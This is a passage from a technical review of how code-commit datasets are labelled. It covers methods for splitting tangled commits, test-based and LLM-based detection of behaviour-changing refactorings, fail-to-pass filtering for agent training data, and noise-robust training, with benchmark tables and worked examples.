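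The example is also easy, since hunks get a perfect score on it. If a programmer renames `tmp` and corrects `<=` on the same line, no grouping of whole lines can separate the two changes.

### Scores on the standard benchmarks

Most of this research uses two collections of artificial tangled commits. The C# collection has 1,612 commits from nine projects, each made by combining two or three original commits. The Java collection has more than 14,000 from ten projects, each combining 2 to 32 originals. The table shows the results that Hou and colleagues report for both collections, with the score for all statements in the last column.

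| Method | C#, changed statements | Java, changed statements | C#, all statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything together | – | 17% | – |
| One group per file | – | 24% | – |
| Barnett and colleagues | 7% | 17% | 13% |
| Herzig and Zeller | 28% | 23% | 66% |
| Flexeme | 34% | – | 83% |
| UTANGO | 46% | 34% | 90% |
| HD-GNN | 50% | 38% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3, simple prompt | 60% | 59% | 90% |
| ColaUntangle with DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 69% | 93% |

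The last column is nearly useless, because most statements in a changed file are unchanged and count as correct by default. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a commit with 95 unchanged statements and 5 changed ones. If a tool correctly groups only three of the five, it scores 60% on the changed statements and 98% on all 100.

Some of the older methods score suspiciously low on C#. If a commit combines at most three originals, the largest contributes at least a third of the changed statements, so putting everything in one group should score at least 33%, and at least 50% when there are only two originals. Two of the methods score below a third, and Flexeme scores barely above it. Either they split commits into far too many fragments, or the scoring is stricter than its published definition suggests. Neither paper gives the one-group score for C#, so it is hard to tell how much the better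 systems improve on leaving commits unsplit.

Language models split mixed commits much better than earlier systems. DeepSeek-V3 with a simple prompt beat the best earlier system by 10 points on C# and 21 on Java, and ColaUntangle's three agents added another 10 to 12 points. The discussion between agents seems to matter more than the graphs. Across both languages, the full system scored 71%, compared with 65% without the graphs and 59% with one agent instead of three, which is about the same as the simple prompt. Memorisation probably explains little of this, because ColaUntangle scored almost as well on 300 new mixtures of commits made after DeepSeek-V3's release.

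Atomizer's results are hard to compare with these. Zhu and colleagues report 57% on the C# collection, 6.5 points above HD-GNN, but they did not test ColaUntangle. At face value, Atomizer's four-agent system does slightly worse than the simple prompt in the table, but the two teams may have tested different commits. Zhu and colleagues write that they used only the newest tenth of each project, but their breakdown by commit size adds up to all 1,612 commits. In that breakdown, Atomizer scores 58% to 60% at every size, while HD-GNN falls from 54% on the smallest commits to 41% on the largest.

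Either system would be affordable for a research dataset but expensive for pretraining. ColaUntangle costs about 3 cents and takes 72 seconds per commit, so splitting the 3,498 commits in Herbold and colleagues' dataset would cost about $100. Splitting the 74 million commits used for Seed-Coder would cost about $2.2 million at the same price.

### Glued commits and real ones

These benchmarks were made by combining separate commits, like the artificial mixtures that Luo and colleagues used to train RECAP, so they may be easier to split than real tangled commits. The C# and Java collections are more realistic because they combine commits that are close in time and touch related code. The mixtures in *Detecting Multiple Semantic Concerns in Tangled Code Commits* are probably even easier to split, since only a few have parts that touch the same file.

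Hou and colleagues examined 50 commits that ColaUntangle had split wrongly and found that in 17 of them, the original commit, which was supposed to have a single purpose, was itself mixed. One of these originals, from the Java library Guava, rewrote the comments on one function and changed the declaration of another more than 240 lines away. ColaUntangle separated the two edits, and the benchmark counted this as an error.

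Zhu and colleagues also tested Atomizer on a small set of real commits that experts had labelled. The table compares scores for changed statements on these commits with those on the glued ones. The older methods' scores on the glued Java commits come from the previous table.

| Method | C#, glued | C#, real | Java, glued | Java, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTANGO | 45% | 39% | 34% | 38% |
| HD-GNN | 51% | 43% | 38% | 49% |
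| Atomizer | 57% | 62% | – | 65% |

If gluing made the task easier, scores should fall on real commits, but the results are mixed. In C#, UTANGO and HD-GNN score lower on real commits than on glued ones, while Atomizer scores higher. In Java, both older methods score higher on real commits. The glued Java commits can have up to 32 parts, whereas earlier studies found three or fewer purposes in over 90% of real tangled commits. Glued benchmarks may therefore be too easy because their parts separate neatly, but also too hard because they have so many parts. The expert-labelled set is also small and was collected to test how well tools detect hidden links, so it may not represent ordinary commits.

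Experts can also disagree about the right answer. Hou and colleagues asked four experienced developers to rate ColaUntangle's explanations. In one case, the tool had separated a bug fix from its tests, exactly as in the reference answer. One participant gave it 2 out of 5 for how well it matched a developer's reasoning, because they saw fixing a fault and testing the fix as one task.

### Judging one function at a time

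A dataset builder who needs only correct labels for functions can skip the grouping and check whether each function's change is part of the fix. Opu, Wang and Chowdhury (2025) tested language models on this task in *LLM-Based Detection of Tangled Code Changes for Higher-Quality Method-Level Bug Datasets*, using 1,764 changes to Java methods (functions).

The best model given only the diff had an F1 score of 0.75, compared with 0.67 for answering "part of a fix" every time. GPT-4o reached 0.88 when it was also given the commit message. A small neural network trained on numerical summaries of the message and diff scored highest, at 0.91.

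The message of one commit to the code checker PMD describes a bug fix, but in the method under review the programmer only shortened the variable name `occurance` to `occ`. GPT-4o labelled this change as part of the fix when it had to answer in one word. When it had to reason first, it correctly identified the change as a rename that could not repair the fault. Keeping `clip` out of the "faulty" class requires the same judgement.

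However, most of the test examples do not come from tangled commits. Of the 868 negative examples, 727 are changes to methods that had never appeared in a bug-fixing commit. A model can reject many of these because their commit messages mention no bug, which may explain why messages raised the scores so much. Most of the positive examples come from commits that changed only one method. Only 307 examples come from fixes that changed several methods and needed labelling by hand, and Opu and colleagues don't report a separate score for them.

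The published figures barely limit what that score could be. GPT-4o's best accuracy was 88%, or about 212 errors. If all of them fell among the 307 hard cases, its accuracy there would be 31%. The true figure is probably much higher, but whether the method can clean a bug dataset depends on its accuracy on these cases.

Opu and colleagues then used GPT-4o to relabel methods in 49 projects and compared the "buggy" methods with the rest on five measurements, including length and complexity. The two groups differed more after relabelling. For example, the share of projects with a large difference in length rose from 37% to 73%. They suggest that relabelling would help bug predictors, but they did not train one.

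A clearer separation does not prove that the labels improved. A method counts as buggy if the model classifies any of its changes as part of a fix, so a method with many changes is more likely to be wrongly labelled buggy. If longer methods change more often, these mistakes alone would make the methods labelled buggy longer on average. Checking a sample of the new labels by hand would show whether this happened.

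### Labelling single lines

Herbold and colleagues' hand-labelled lines allow a stricter test because they come from real bug-fixing commits. Härtel used 212 of them. Simple prompts gave the model the hunk with one line marked, while agents could also search the whole repository. Härtel tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mistral Large 3 in both ways, and Llama 3.3 with simple prompts only.

The approaches matched the human label for 46% to 58% of the lines, compared with 37% for always answering "test". Agents scored 50% to 56%, no better than simple prompts, so access to the rest of the project did not help.

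These scores look worse than they are because the volunteers had not agreed on a label for 42 of the lines. The correct answer for those lines was "unclear", which the models almost never gave. The best agent never gave it, so all 119 of its correct answers were among the 170 lines with an agreed label, and its accuracy on those lines was 70%. Always answering "test" would get 46% of them right.

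Härtel also examined 34 of the lines on which at least two approaches disagreed with the human label. The instructions allowed more than one answer in 18 cases, the human label should change in 7, and the models were clearly wrong in only 6. The ambiguous cases included formatting that could count as refactoring, refactoring inside test code, and tests that check the fix. The line labels mix the purpose of a change with what was changed, as the Conventional Commits types do.

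The sample contains only one refactoring line, so this test provides almost no evidence about the distinction central to `clip`. Testing that distinction would require a sample with many refactored lines from production code, where the volunteers often disagreed. The models tested are also well behind current ones.

### Splits that leave working code

A grouping score counts all mistakes equally, although some break the program. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a patch that renames the only entry in a table of storage systems from `local` to `sqlite` and changes the default setting to match. If a tool puts these two edits in separate commits, the program crashes on loading after the first commit, whichever edit it contains.

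The RucTangle system therefore runs the code. An agent proposes an ordered series of commits, and the system applies them one at a time, checking after each that the project's tests can at least load. If a check fails, the system tries a different order, then asks the agent to revise the plan up to twice. As a last resort, it merges neighbouring commits until the check passes.

Jiang and colleagues tried five methods on 131 large patches that a coding agent had written for Python projects. Every version in RucTangle's histories loaded, which its last step almost guarantees, but it still split the typical patch into eight commits. The table shows how often the other methods produced a history with at least one version that failed to load.

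| Method | Histories with a version that fails to load |
|---|---|
| Armchr, which combines code analysis with a language model | 20.6% |
| Atomizer, adapted to Python | 26.2% |
| One commit per file | 27.5% |
| One commit per hunk | 37.4% |

The researchers tested their own adaptation of Atomizer, which groups changes by the similarity of numerical text summaries, so the original might do better or worse. Splitting by hunk, which was perfect on the constructed commit, failed most often on these patches. A version that loads can still behave wrongly. For example, if the constructed commit's test came before its fix, the code would load but the new test would fail.

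To measure whether the histories were useful, the researchers then collected 453 agent-written patches that had broken existing tests and asked other agents to fix the failures, with or without a split history of the patch. The table shows the share of repair attempts that succeeded. The last four models each had one attempt at a sample of 150 patches.

| Repair model | No history | Armchr | Atomizer | RucTangle | Gain with RucTangle |
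|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 26.9% | 28.8% | 28.8% | 31.3% | +4.4 points |
| Nemotron | 30.8% | 31.3% | 32.3% | 36.0% | +5.2 points |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 29.3% | – | – | 36.0% | +6.7 points |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 50.0% | – | – | 53.3% | +3.3 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.3% | – | – | 61.3% | 0 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 50.0% | – | – | 48.7% | −1.3 points |

The 5.2-point improvement reported in the abstract is for Nemotron, the better of the two models tested on all the patches. The two models gained 4.8 points on average. The results on the smaller sample are less certain, since MiMo's gain amounts to ten patches and GPT-6-Luna's loss to two. The two models with the highest success rates without a history gained least, apart from Qwen3.7-Flash, which started level with GPT-6-Luna.

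The agents given RucTangle's histories were also told which commit had probably caused the failure. The researchers could identify this commit by running the broken tests at different points in the history, because every version loads. Agents given the other methods' histories did not get this information, and they gained only 0.5 to 1.9 points. The experiment does not separate the effect of better splitting from the effect of the extra information.

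It also measures the value of split commits as context for a working agent, not as training data. A model trained on them would learn from every group and every message, including the wrong ones. In one of the test patches, an agent had mistakenly deleted code that adds line breaks to a program's help text. RucTangle put the deletion in a commit whose generated message described the line breaks as "redundant". One repair agent found the deleted code but kept returning to that message, and it ran out of steps without restoring the code. A model trained on the same commit and message would learn that the deletion was a clean-up.

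## Running the code to see whether behaviour changed

Researchers run the same tests on the code before and after a commit and compare the results. This gives evidence about the commit that does not depend on how anyone described it. For example, a generated commit message can describe line breaks deleted from the help text as redundant, but a test that checks that text will fail without them.

### What two test runs can show

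If a test passes on one version and fails on the other, and nothing else differed between the runs, the commit changed what the program does. If every test gives the same result on both, the commit may still have changed behaviour that the tests missed, because tests try only a few of a usually unlimited number of inputs. No general method can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike.

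In the constructed commit, the new test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, which proves that the behaviour of `mean` changed. No test calls `clip`, so the results would be the same whether the programmer had renamed a variable in `clip` or broken it.

Existing tests expose few behaviour changes in practice. In *ChangeGuard*, Gröninger, Souza and Pradel (2024) labelled 224 changes to single Python functions by hand and found that 131 changed behaviour. The projects' own tests exposed only 10 of these. They missed 29, and the other 92 had no usable test results, for example because the project failed to build. Test results also differed before and after 2 of the 93 changes that preserved behaviour, possibly because of flaky tests, which can pass or fail on the same code.

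One of the changes, in the web-crawling tool Scrapy, had the message "Simplify retry_times assignment statement". The old code used a request's own retry limit whenever it had one, even if the limit was zero. The new code used `or` to choose between that limit and the default. Python treats zero as false, so a request that should never be retried now got the default number of retries. The developers noticed several days later.

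Gröninger and colleagues' tool, also called ChangeGuard, looks for such differences without the project's tests. It runs the old and new versions of a function side by side on the same inputs. A small neural model supplies plausible values for anything missing, such as the result of a call to another function. The tool compares the two versions' return values, printed output, exceptions and calls to other functions. It makes up to 300 attempts, each with different values.

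ChangeGuard found 91 of the 131 changes, including the one in Scrapy, but it also raised 27 false alarms. In 21 of those, the programmer had moved, removed or altered a call to another function. ChangeGuard doesn't run the other function, so it counts any difference in the calls as a change in behaviour. It also handles only one function at a time, and the researchers had to match renamed variables by hand.

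Better tests help, but they still miss some behaviour changes. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) ran thousands of automatically generated inputs through refactorings by six language models, including the now old GPT-4o. Depending on the model and task, 19% to 35% of the refactorings changed behaviour. The test suites that came with the code missed about a fifth of these refactorings.

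### When a renamed function breaks the test

Tests call functions by name, so if a commit renames `mean` to `average` and updates the test to match, the old test fails on the new code and the new test fails on the old code. In Java, neither combination compiles. A simple comparison would report a failure even though the calculation is the same. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that found renaming classes or attributes is very likely to break existing tests.

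Ayub, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *SemaDiff*, avoid the problem by testing the changed code indirectly. Their system works on Java commits in three steps:

1. It finds the classes that the commit changed and any unchanged classes that call them.
2. A language model writes a new class that calls the changed code through public methods available in both versions. If the class doesn't compile on both, the model tries again.
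3. The model reads the diff and writes tests for the new class and the unchanged callers. The system runs these tests on both versions.

If any test gives different results, SemaDiff classifies the commit as behaviour-changing, and otherwise as behaviour-preserving.

In one commit, a programmer renamed the private method `defensiveCopy` to `clone`. A test that called either name would fail on one of the versions. The model instead wrote a class that stores an array through one public method, changes the original array, and reads the stored copy back through another public method. This runs the renamed method without calling it by name.

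Tests that used the generated classes exposed about 98% of the behavioural changes that SemaDiff detected, compared with about 15% for tests that used existing callers. Half of the commits had no existing callers to test, which is common in libraries because their functions are written for other people's programs to call.

### Results on 183 refactoring commits

Ayub and colleagues tested SemaDiff on 183 commits from seven Java projects. RefactoringMiner had found at least one refactoring in each commit, and three of the researchers independently labelled whether the commit also changed behaviour. They settled 41 ambiguous cases by discussion. The paper is inconsistent about which class has 95 commits and which has 88. This report follows the paper's table and results, which use 95 commits that changed behaviour and 88 that preserved it.

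With GPT-5 as its language model, SemaDiff classified 76% of the commits correctly. For behaviour-changing commits, its precision was 100% and its recall 59%. These percentages imply that it detected 53 of these commits, missed 37 and failed to run on 5. It correctly classified 86 of the behaviour-preserving commits and failed to run on the other 2.

This method should have perfect precision, because if the behaviour is the same and the tests are not flaky, no test can give a different result, however badly written it is. Versions of SemaDiff with weaker language models also had 100% precision, as did one that used Randoop, an older rule-based test generator. They did worse because they missed more changes or failed to run. The Randoop version produced tests for only 100 of the 183 commits.

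Recall is low partly because detecting a change depends on choosing the right test. In an Apache library, a method called `getTokenList` used to copy an array of tokens into a new list and return the copy. A programmer shortened the method to return `Arrays.asList(tokens)`, which is a fixed-size view of the original array instead of a copy. The edit looks like a harmless refactoring, but code that adds a token to the list now crashes, and code that replaces a token also changes the library's internal array. A test that adds a token would pass on the old version and fail on the new one, while a test that only compares the contents of the two lists would pass on both.

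SemaDiff's instructions may also lower its recall, because they tell the model to write only passing tests if the commit is a pure refactoring. A model that mistakes a behavioural change for a refactoring may therefore never look for a difference. Ayub and colleagues also labelled any added functionality as a behavioural change, even making a private method public. SemaDiff may be unable to detect some of these changes, because tests that must compile on both versions cannot call a method available only in the new one.

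### Judging the diff without running it

PurityChecker, an extension of RefactoringMiner, tries to recognise pure refactorings from the code alone. It matches the statements before and after a refactoring and checks whether every difference follows one of its rules. *SWE-Refactor* (Xu, Yang and Chen, 2026) gives PurityChecker's average precision as 95% and its recall as 88%.

PurityChecker did much worse on the SemaDiff commits. It supports only nine types of refactoring and gave no result for 119 of the 183 commits (65%). Ayub and colleagues describe its accuracy on the rest as high, but their figures imply that it was right about only 38 of 64 (59%).

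The difference may arise because PurityChecker classifies individual refactorings, whereas the SemaDiff labels apply to whole commits. A commit can contain a pure refactoring in one method and a functional change in another, and Ayub and colleagues deliberately chose such tangled commits for the behaviour-changing class.

The three language models tested read only the diff and gave an answer for every commit. They classified 78% to 87% of the commits correctly, so all three were more accurate than SemaDiff. However, only 81% to 84% of the commits they labelled behaviour-changing actually changed behaviour. The table shows the counts implied by the published percentages.

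| Method | Called "changing" | Correct | Called "preserving" | Correct | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemaDiff with GPT-5 | 53 | 53 (100%) | 123 | 86 (70%) | 7 |
| GPT-5 reading the diff | 103 | 87 (84%) | 80 | 72 (90%) | 0 |
| PurityChecker | 48 | 32 (67%) | 16 | 6 (38%) | 119 |

GPT-5 recognised 87 of the 95 behavioural changes by reading, but the tests it wrote for SemaDiff exposed only 53. The tests therefore missed at least 34 changes that GPT-5 recognised by reading.

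### Which mistakes spoil a dataset

Someone who wants a clean set of refactorings would keep the commits labelled "preserving", but that set would also include any behaviour changes that were missed. SemaDiff's set would contain 37 behaviour-changing commits out of 123 (30%), and GPT-5's would contain 8 out of 80 (10%). SemaDiff's perfect precision doesn't help here, because it applies only to the commits labelled behaviour-changing, which this person would discard.

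Someone who wants fixes would start from the commits labelled "changing", so any false alarms would end up in their set. SemaDiff's set would contain none, while 16 of GPT-5's 103 commits (16%) would be refactorings. But SemaDiff would miss 42 of the 95 real changes, compared with 8 for GPT-5.

The balance also depends on how common behavioural changes are. The next table applies the same error rates to two imaginary collections of 1,000 commits.

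| Commits that change behaviour | Method | Called "changing" | Correct | Called "preserving" | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 of 1,000 | SemaDiff | 446 | 100% | 507 | 39% |
| 800 of 1,000 | GPT-5 | 769 | 95% | 231 | 71% |
| 200 of 1,000 | SemaDiff | 112 | 100% | 860 | 91% |
| 200 of 1,000 | GPT-5 | 329 | 56% | 671 | 97% |

Reading the diff is good enough for many purposes when most commits in a collection are fixes. It keeps far more of the behavioural changes than running the code does, and 95% of the commits it selects do change behaviour. Running the code is most useful for finding rare behavioural changes among supposed refactorings, where nearly half of the commits GPT-5 flags would be false positives.

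For a clean set of refactorings, it makes sense to keep only commits that GPT-5 labels as behaviour-preserving and for which SemaDiff's tests show no change in behaviour. On the 183 commits, this would leave at most 8 behavioural changes, and fewer if SemaDiff caught any that GPT-5 missed. The paper doesn't report how the two methods' mistakes overlap.

Researchers who need pure refactorings already combine several checks. Xu and colleagues used PurityChecker to select six types of refactoring, then compiled the code, ran the tests and discarded refactorings that no test exercised. They kept 1,099 refactorings from 18 Java projects and found no impure ones in a hand-checked sample of 200. *Understanding the Energy Impact of Software Refactoring* (2026) checked that both versions compiled and that unchanged tests exercised the modified code. Manual inspection then removed another 62 commits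 that were not pure refactorings, about 11% of those that had passed the automatic checks, leaving 481.

Labelling a whole commit doesn't separate a fix from the clean-up around it. The constructed commit changes behaviour, so a perfect classifier would label it "changing" without identifying the renaming in `clip`. Comparing each function's behaviour before and after the commit would be more useful, because it should show a change in `mean` and none in `clip` or `report`, which are the labels that a fault detector needs. But even a proven change in one function isn't necessarily a fix, since the programmer may have added a feature or introduced a bug.

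### Commits that make a failing test pass

Builders of datasets for coding agents use a stricter rule and keep a commit only if at least one test fails before the commit and passes after it. Such a test is called fail-to-pass, and one that passes both times is called pass-to-pass. A fail-to-pass test gives some evidence that the commit did what the programmer wanted, and it can later be used to check an agent's solution.

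Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Next*, applied this rule to merged pull requests from 3,971 Python repositories. They ran the same tests on the code before and after each merge and sorted the results into two groups:

- **Improved:** tests that did not pass before and pass after
- **Regressed:** tests that passed before and do not pass after

They kept a pull request only if at least one test improved and none regressed. Of 102,582 candidates, 2,308 (2.2%) met this condition.

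| Outcome | Share of candidates |
|---|---|
| No improvement in the tests | 74.5% |
| Tests failed to run properly | 20.8% |
| Set-up failed | 2.5% |
| Kept | 2.2% |

The first row includes refactorings, which should not make a failing test pass. Discarding refactorings helps people who are collecting fixes, but the rule also discards functional changes that the tests don't cover. The code formatter Black contributed 294 candidates and no tasks. One rejected change was titled "Preserve line endings when formatting a file in place", which describes a change in behaviour. Only one test was available for comparison, and its result did not improve.

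The rule is especially likely to miss fixes committed without a new test. Gröninger and colleagues collected 131 behavioural changes that came without new tests, and existing tests exposed only 10 of them. The rule therefore favours projects whose programmers write a test for each fix. Only 311 of the 3,971 repositories contributed anything to SWE-Next.

Other teams apply similar rules on a larger scale. In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) started with about 580,000 candidates whose pull requests added or changed tests. They added only the new tests to the old code and ran the whole test suite, then added the rest of the change and ran it again. They repeated this three times to exclude flaky tests, and three language models all had to rate the issue as clear enough to work from. This left 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages. The *Beam Model Technical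 Report* (2026) describes the same fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass checks in recent training data for coding agents.

It is less clear how much these rules improve the trained models. Liang and colleagues trained one small model on 400 successful agent runs from SWE-Next and a copy on 400 from R2E-Gym, an older dataset. The SWE-Next model solved 8.2% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified and the R2E-Gym model solved 7.8%, a difference of two issues. On SWE-bench Lite they solved 6.7% and 5%, a difference of five issues. R2E-Gym also uses tests to check solutions, so the comparison does not measure the effect of fail-to-pass filtering.

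### Incidental edits inside a passing patch

The constructed commit would pass the SWE-Next rule because of its new test. It is well within the dataset's size limits of five files and 200 changed lines, not counting tests. The reference solution would then contain everything the commit changed outside the test file, including the renaming and reformatting. Like the metadata filters, the test rule accepts or rejects the whole change.

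Real reference solutions contain such edits too. Tian and colleagues examined the developers' patches for 128 Java issues in Multi-SWE-bench, a benchmark that judges solutions by running tests. They confirmed that none of the issues was mainly a request for refactoring. RefactoringMiner still detected refactorings in 47 of the patches (37%), with an average of 1.75 per patch across all 128. Some of these may have helped with the fix, for example by moving code into a new method that the repair needed. Agents' patches for the same issues contained fewer refactorings, averaging 0.66 per patch, and 21% of the patches had at least one.

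In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the tests, so a model doesn't have to copy these edits. But a rename can still make a correct repair fail if the tests use the new name. If a programmer fixes `mean` and renames it `average` in the same commit, an agent that fixes `mean` but keeps the old name will fail a test that calls `average`. To reduce this problem, Badertdinov and colleagues attach to each task a list of the names and signatures that its tests use.

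One way to remove incidental edits would be to take out parts of a patch and keep the smallest version that still passes the tests, as Dallmeier did in 2010. For the constructed commit, this would leave the two lines of the guard. However, the method can also remove necessary edits that the tests don't cover. If it removed the new first line of `clip` but kept the line that returns `kept`, the function would crash when called, but the tests would still pass because none of them calls it. Jiang and colleagues' check that each version loads would also miss the error, because Python would raise it only when `clip` ran. Comparing the shortened patch with the full one, function by function, would be more likely to find it.

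## Training methods that tolerate wrong labels

Running tests exposes only some of the wrong labels. Other methods keep the imperfect data and change the training so that wrong labels do less harm. Most of them make an assumption about how the errors arise, and commit data often violates that assumption.

### A matrix of labelling errors

The standard model of label noise is a matrix T. Its entry Tᵢⱼ is the chance that an example whose true class is i carries the label j. Suppose a dataset of functions has these error rates:

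| True class | Labelled "faulty" | Labelled "clean" |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Clean | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If a dataset labels 90% of faulty functions and 30% of correct ones "faulty", and 20% of the functions of some kind are faulty, then it labels 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 42% of that kind "faulty". Ordinary training would teach a classifier to give such functions a 42% chance of being faulty, about twice the true figure.

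*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) proposed two corrections. One of them, forward correction, multiplies the classifier's prediction by the matrix and compares the result with the label. A prediction of 20% becomes 42%, which matches the labels, so training no longer pushes the classifier away from the right answer.

Backward correction multiplies the losses by the inverse of the matrix. For a function labelled "faulty", the corrected loss is 1.17 times the loss for "faulty" minus 0.17 times the loss for "clean". For one labelled "clean", it is 1.5 times the loss for "clean" minus 0.5 times the loss for "faulty". On average, the corrected loss equals the loss with the true labels. Forward correction often worked better, possibly because the weights in backward correction can differ by orders of magnitude.

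Both corrections need a good estimate of the matrix. In one experiment with 100 image classes, estimation errors removed most of the gain. Manual audits of security datasets provide only part of the data needed for this estimate, because they have mostly checked the "vulnerable" labels and not the "safe" ones.

### When the error rate depends on the commit

The matrix gives every clean function the same chance of a wrong label. In commit data, that chance is higher for functions from large commits, which change more code unrelated to the fault.

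Suppose a clean function has a 10% chance of being labelled "faulty" if it comes from a small commit and a 60% chance if it comes from a large one. If 60% of the clean functions come from small commits, the average is still 30%, so the matrix above looks correct. The next table shows what happens if 20% of the functions in each group are really faulty and the rate at which faulty functions are labelled clean stays the same.

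| Source | Really faulty | Labelled "faulty" | Estimate after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small commits | 20% | 26% | 0% |
| Large commits | 20% | 66% | 60% |

The correction subtracts 0.3 from the labelled share and divides by 0.6. For small commits the result is negative, so the nearest possible estimate is zero. The correction widens the gap between the two groups from 40 points to 60, when the gap should be zero. A detector that is given only the function, and not the size of the commit, can still learn features that are common in large commits, such as variable names that programmers tend to tidy.

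A separate matrix for each kind of commit would fix this example, but each kind would need its own hand-checked sample. The 2016 paper left open whether its approach could handle errors that vary from one example to the next. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes later work that estimates such a matrix from a selected subset of the examples.

The errors also depend on the labelling method. *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared three automatic ways of finding security fixes in OpenSSL, a cryptography library. Two used the same information but had only 16 commits in common, and each found more than 100 that the other two methods did not. The third searched commit messages for patterns related to vulnerabilities and returned 1,086 commits, 951 of which the others did not find. A matrix estimated for one of these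 methods would probably not fit another.

Tran and colleagues built 28 datasets from OpenSSL and the Linux kernel to train models that predict which commits introduce vulnerabilities. The best labels for flagging and ranking risky commits came from identifying fixes by hand and tracing them back with a version of SZZ designed for vulnerabilities. A strict automatic search for fixes, combined with tracing by a language model, worked best for locating the vulnerable lines.

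### Dropping examples with a high loss

Other methods try to find the individual wrong labels. They rely on the tendency of models to learn frequent patterns before they memorise exceptions. A label that is wrong at random fits no pattern, so its loss should stay high for longer. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Label Learning for Program Understanding* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes one such method, Co-teaching, which trains two networks side by side. In each batch, each network selects the examples with the smallest loss and passes them to the other for training.

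*Leveraging Self-Paced Learning for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2025) starts training with code that is easy for the model and gradually adds harder code.

Zhao, Fard and Wu (2025), in *MANTRA*, apply loss-based selection to the fine-tuning of code models, in three steps:

1. Train on all the examples for three or five epochs (passes through the data), depending on the task.
2. Fit a Gaussian mixture, which is a sum of bell curves, to the losses of the individual examples. A statistical criterion chooses the number of curves.
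3. Drop the examples whose losses stay high and continue training on the rest.

MANTRA was tested on five models, with 0.12 to 7.6 billion parameters, and on two tasks, summarising Python functions and classifying commits by intent. The commit task used seven labels, including "Bug", "Refactor" and "Test". In the tests, 5%, 10% or 15% of the training examples were corrupted at random, and MANTRA was compared only with ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows F1 scores for commit intent.

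| Model | Ordinary, no added noise | MANTRA, no added noise | Ordinary, 15% noise | MANTRA, 15% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 69.4% | 67.9% | 56.8% | 56.9% |
| CodeT5+ | 68.2% | 67.9% | 61.3% | 67.5% |
| CodeLlama | 68.8% | 72.0% | 59.6% | 69.2% |
| StarCoder2 | 68.5% | 64.2% | 58.6% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 58.7% | 61.1% | 44.8% | 52.3% |

With 15% noise, MANTRA raised the scores of four models by 6 to 10 points and made no difference to CodeBERT. Without added noise, it lowered the scores of three models, probably because it dropped good examples. The training set had only 700 commits and the test set 88, so chance could account for several points. For instance, CodeBERT with ordinary fine-tuning did worse with 10% noise than with 15%.

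According to the abstract, MANTRA improved all the models on both tasks. However, CodeLlama's summaries got worse at every noise level. Qwen2.5-Coder's summaries improved most. With 15% noise, their score for overlap with the reference summaries rose from 2.66 to 9.51.

The corrupted summaries were also unusually easy to detect, because Zhao and colleagues had replaced the original text with random words. A real mismatch is more likely to be a fluent description of the wrong code. Even so, loss clearly separated the corrupted summaries from the others in only some models. After ten epochs with 5% noise, CodeBERT's average loss was 4.00 on corrupted summaries and 2.05 on the others, but the losses of StarCoder2 and Qwen2.5-Coder did not form two distinct groups.

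*Noise-Robust Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Language Models via External Guidance* (2023) found a similar problem in ordinary text classification. Pretrained models memorised wrong labels early in fine-tuning, so their own confidence was a poor guide to which labels were wrong. The paper's method instead uses the confidence of a separate large language model.

### Filtering before fine-tuning

If training drops an example after five epochs, the model has already learned from it. RobustFT, a 2026 method for code models, avoids this by fine-tuning twice. It uses the first run only to find wrong labels, by tracking how the model's internal representation of each example moves during training. The representations of mislabelled examples move significantly further, probably because the model first places an example near similar code and then has to move it to fit the wrong label. RobustFT removes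 these examples and restarts fine-tuning with the rest.

RobustFT beat five other methods at finding wrong labels and at improving the final model in 36 experiments with various models, datasets, noise types and noise rates. Its developers varied the noise, which suggests they added most of it artificially. If so, the results, like MANTRA's, are weak evidence about commits.

Confident learning also filters the data before training, but it uses the data to estimate the matrix of labelling errors. It splits the data into parts and predicts the labels of each part with a simple classifier trained on the others. An example counts as probably mislabelled if the classifier gives another class a high enough probability. Confident learning estimates the matrix from the counts of these examples and uses it to decide how many examples to remove, starting with those where the classifier disagrees most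 strongly with the label.

In *Confident Learning-based Network for Detecting Bug-Inducing Commits on SZZ with Noisy Labels*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested confident learning on real bugs without adding noise. Their model ranks the lines that a fix deleted by how likely each is to be the root cause, and SZZ uses the ranking to choose where to start tracing. The data covers 675 bugs with hand-checked root causes. Confident learning raised the share of bug-inducing commits ranked first from 80.7% to 82.7%, or about 16 more of the 819 commits. Six other methods for filtering out wrong labels scored between 78.4% and 79.8%, which is worse than no filtering.

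The gain may be small because hand-checked data contains few errors to remove. Part of it may also come from an easier test. Sun and colleagues describe filtering the initial data before building the graphs their model learns from, and the filter may also have removed difficult examples from the test data.

### Replacing doubtful labels

Some methods change a doubtful example's label instead of dropping the example. The simplest version takes a weighted average of the label and the model's prediction. If a function is labelled "faulty" but the model predicts a 20% chance that it is faulty, equal weights produce a new target of 60%.

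*RobustFT* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2024), a method for language models that is unrelated to the other method of the same name, uses several models to find doubtful answers in the training data. It replaces those answers and keeps only examples on which the model's response has low entropy, meaning that the model is fairly certain.

Agreement between models is good evidence for a label only if the models make different mistakes. Models trained on similar commit histories may have learned the same shortcut and so agree on the same wrong label. A model that relabels its own training data can also reinforce its mistakes, a problem that *Screening, Rectifying, and Re-Screening* (2025) calls self-confirmation bias.

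### The wrong labels that survive

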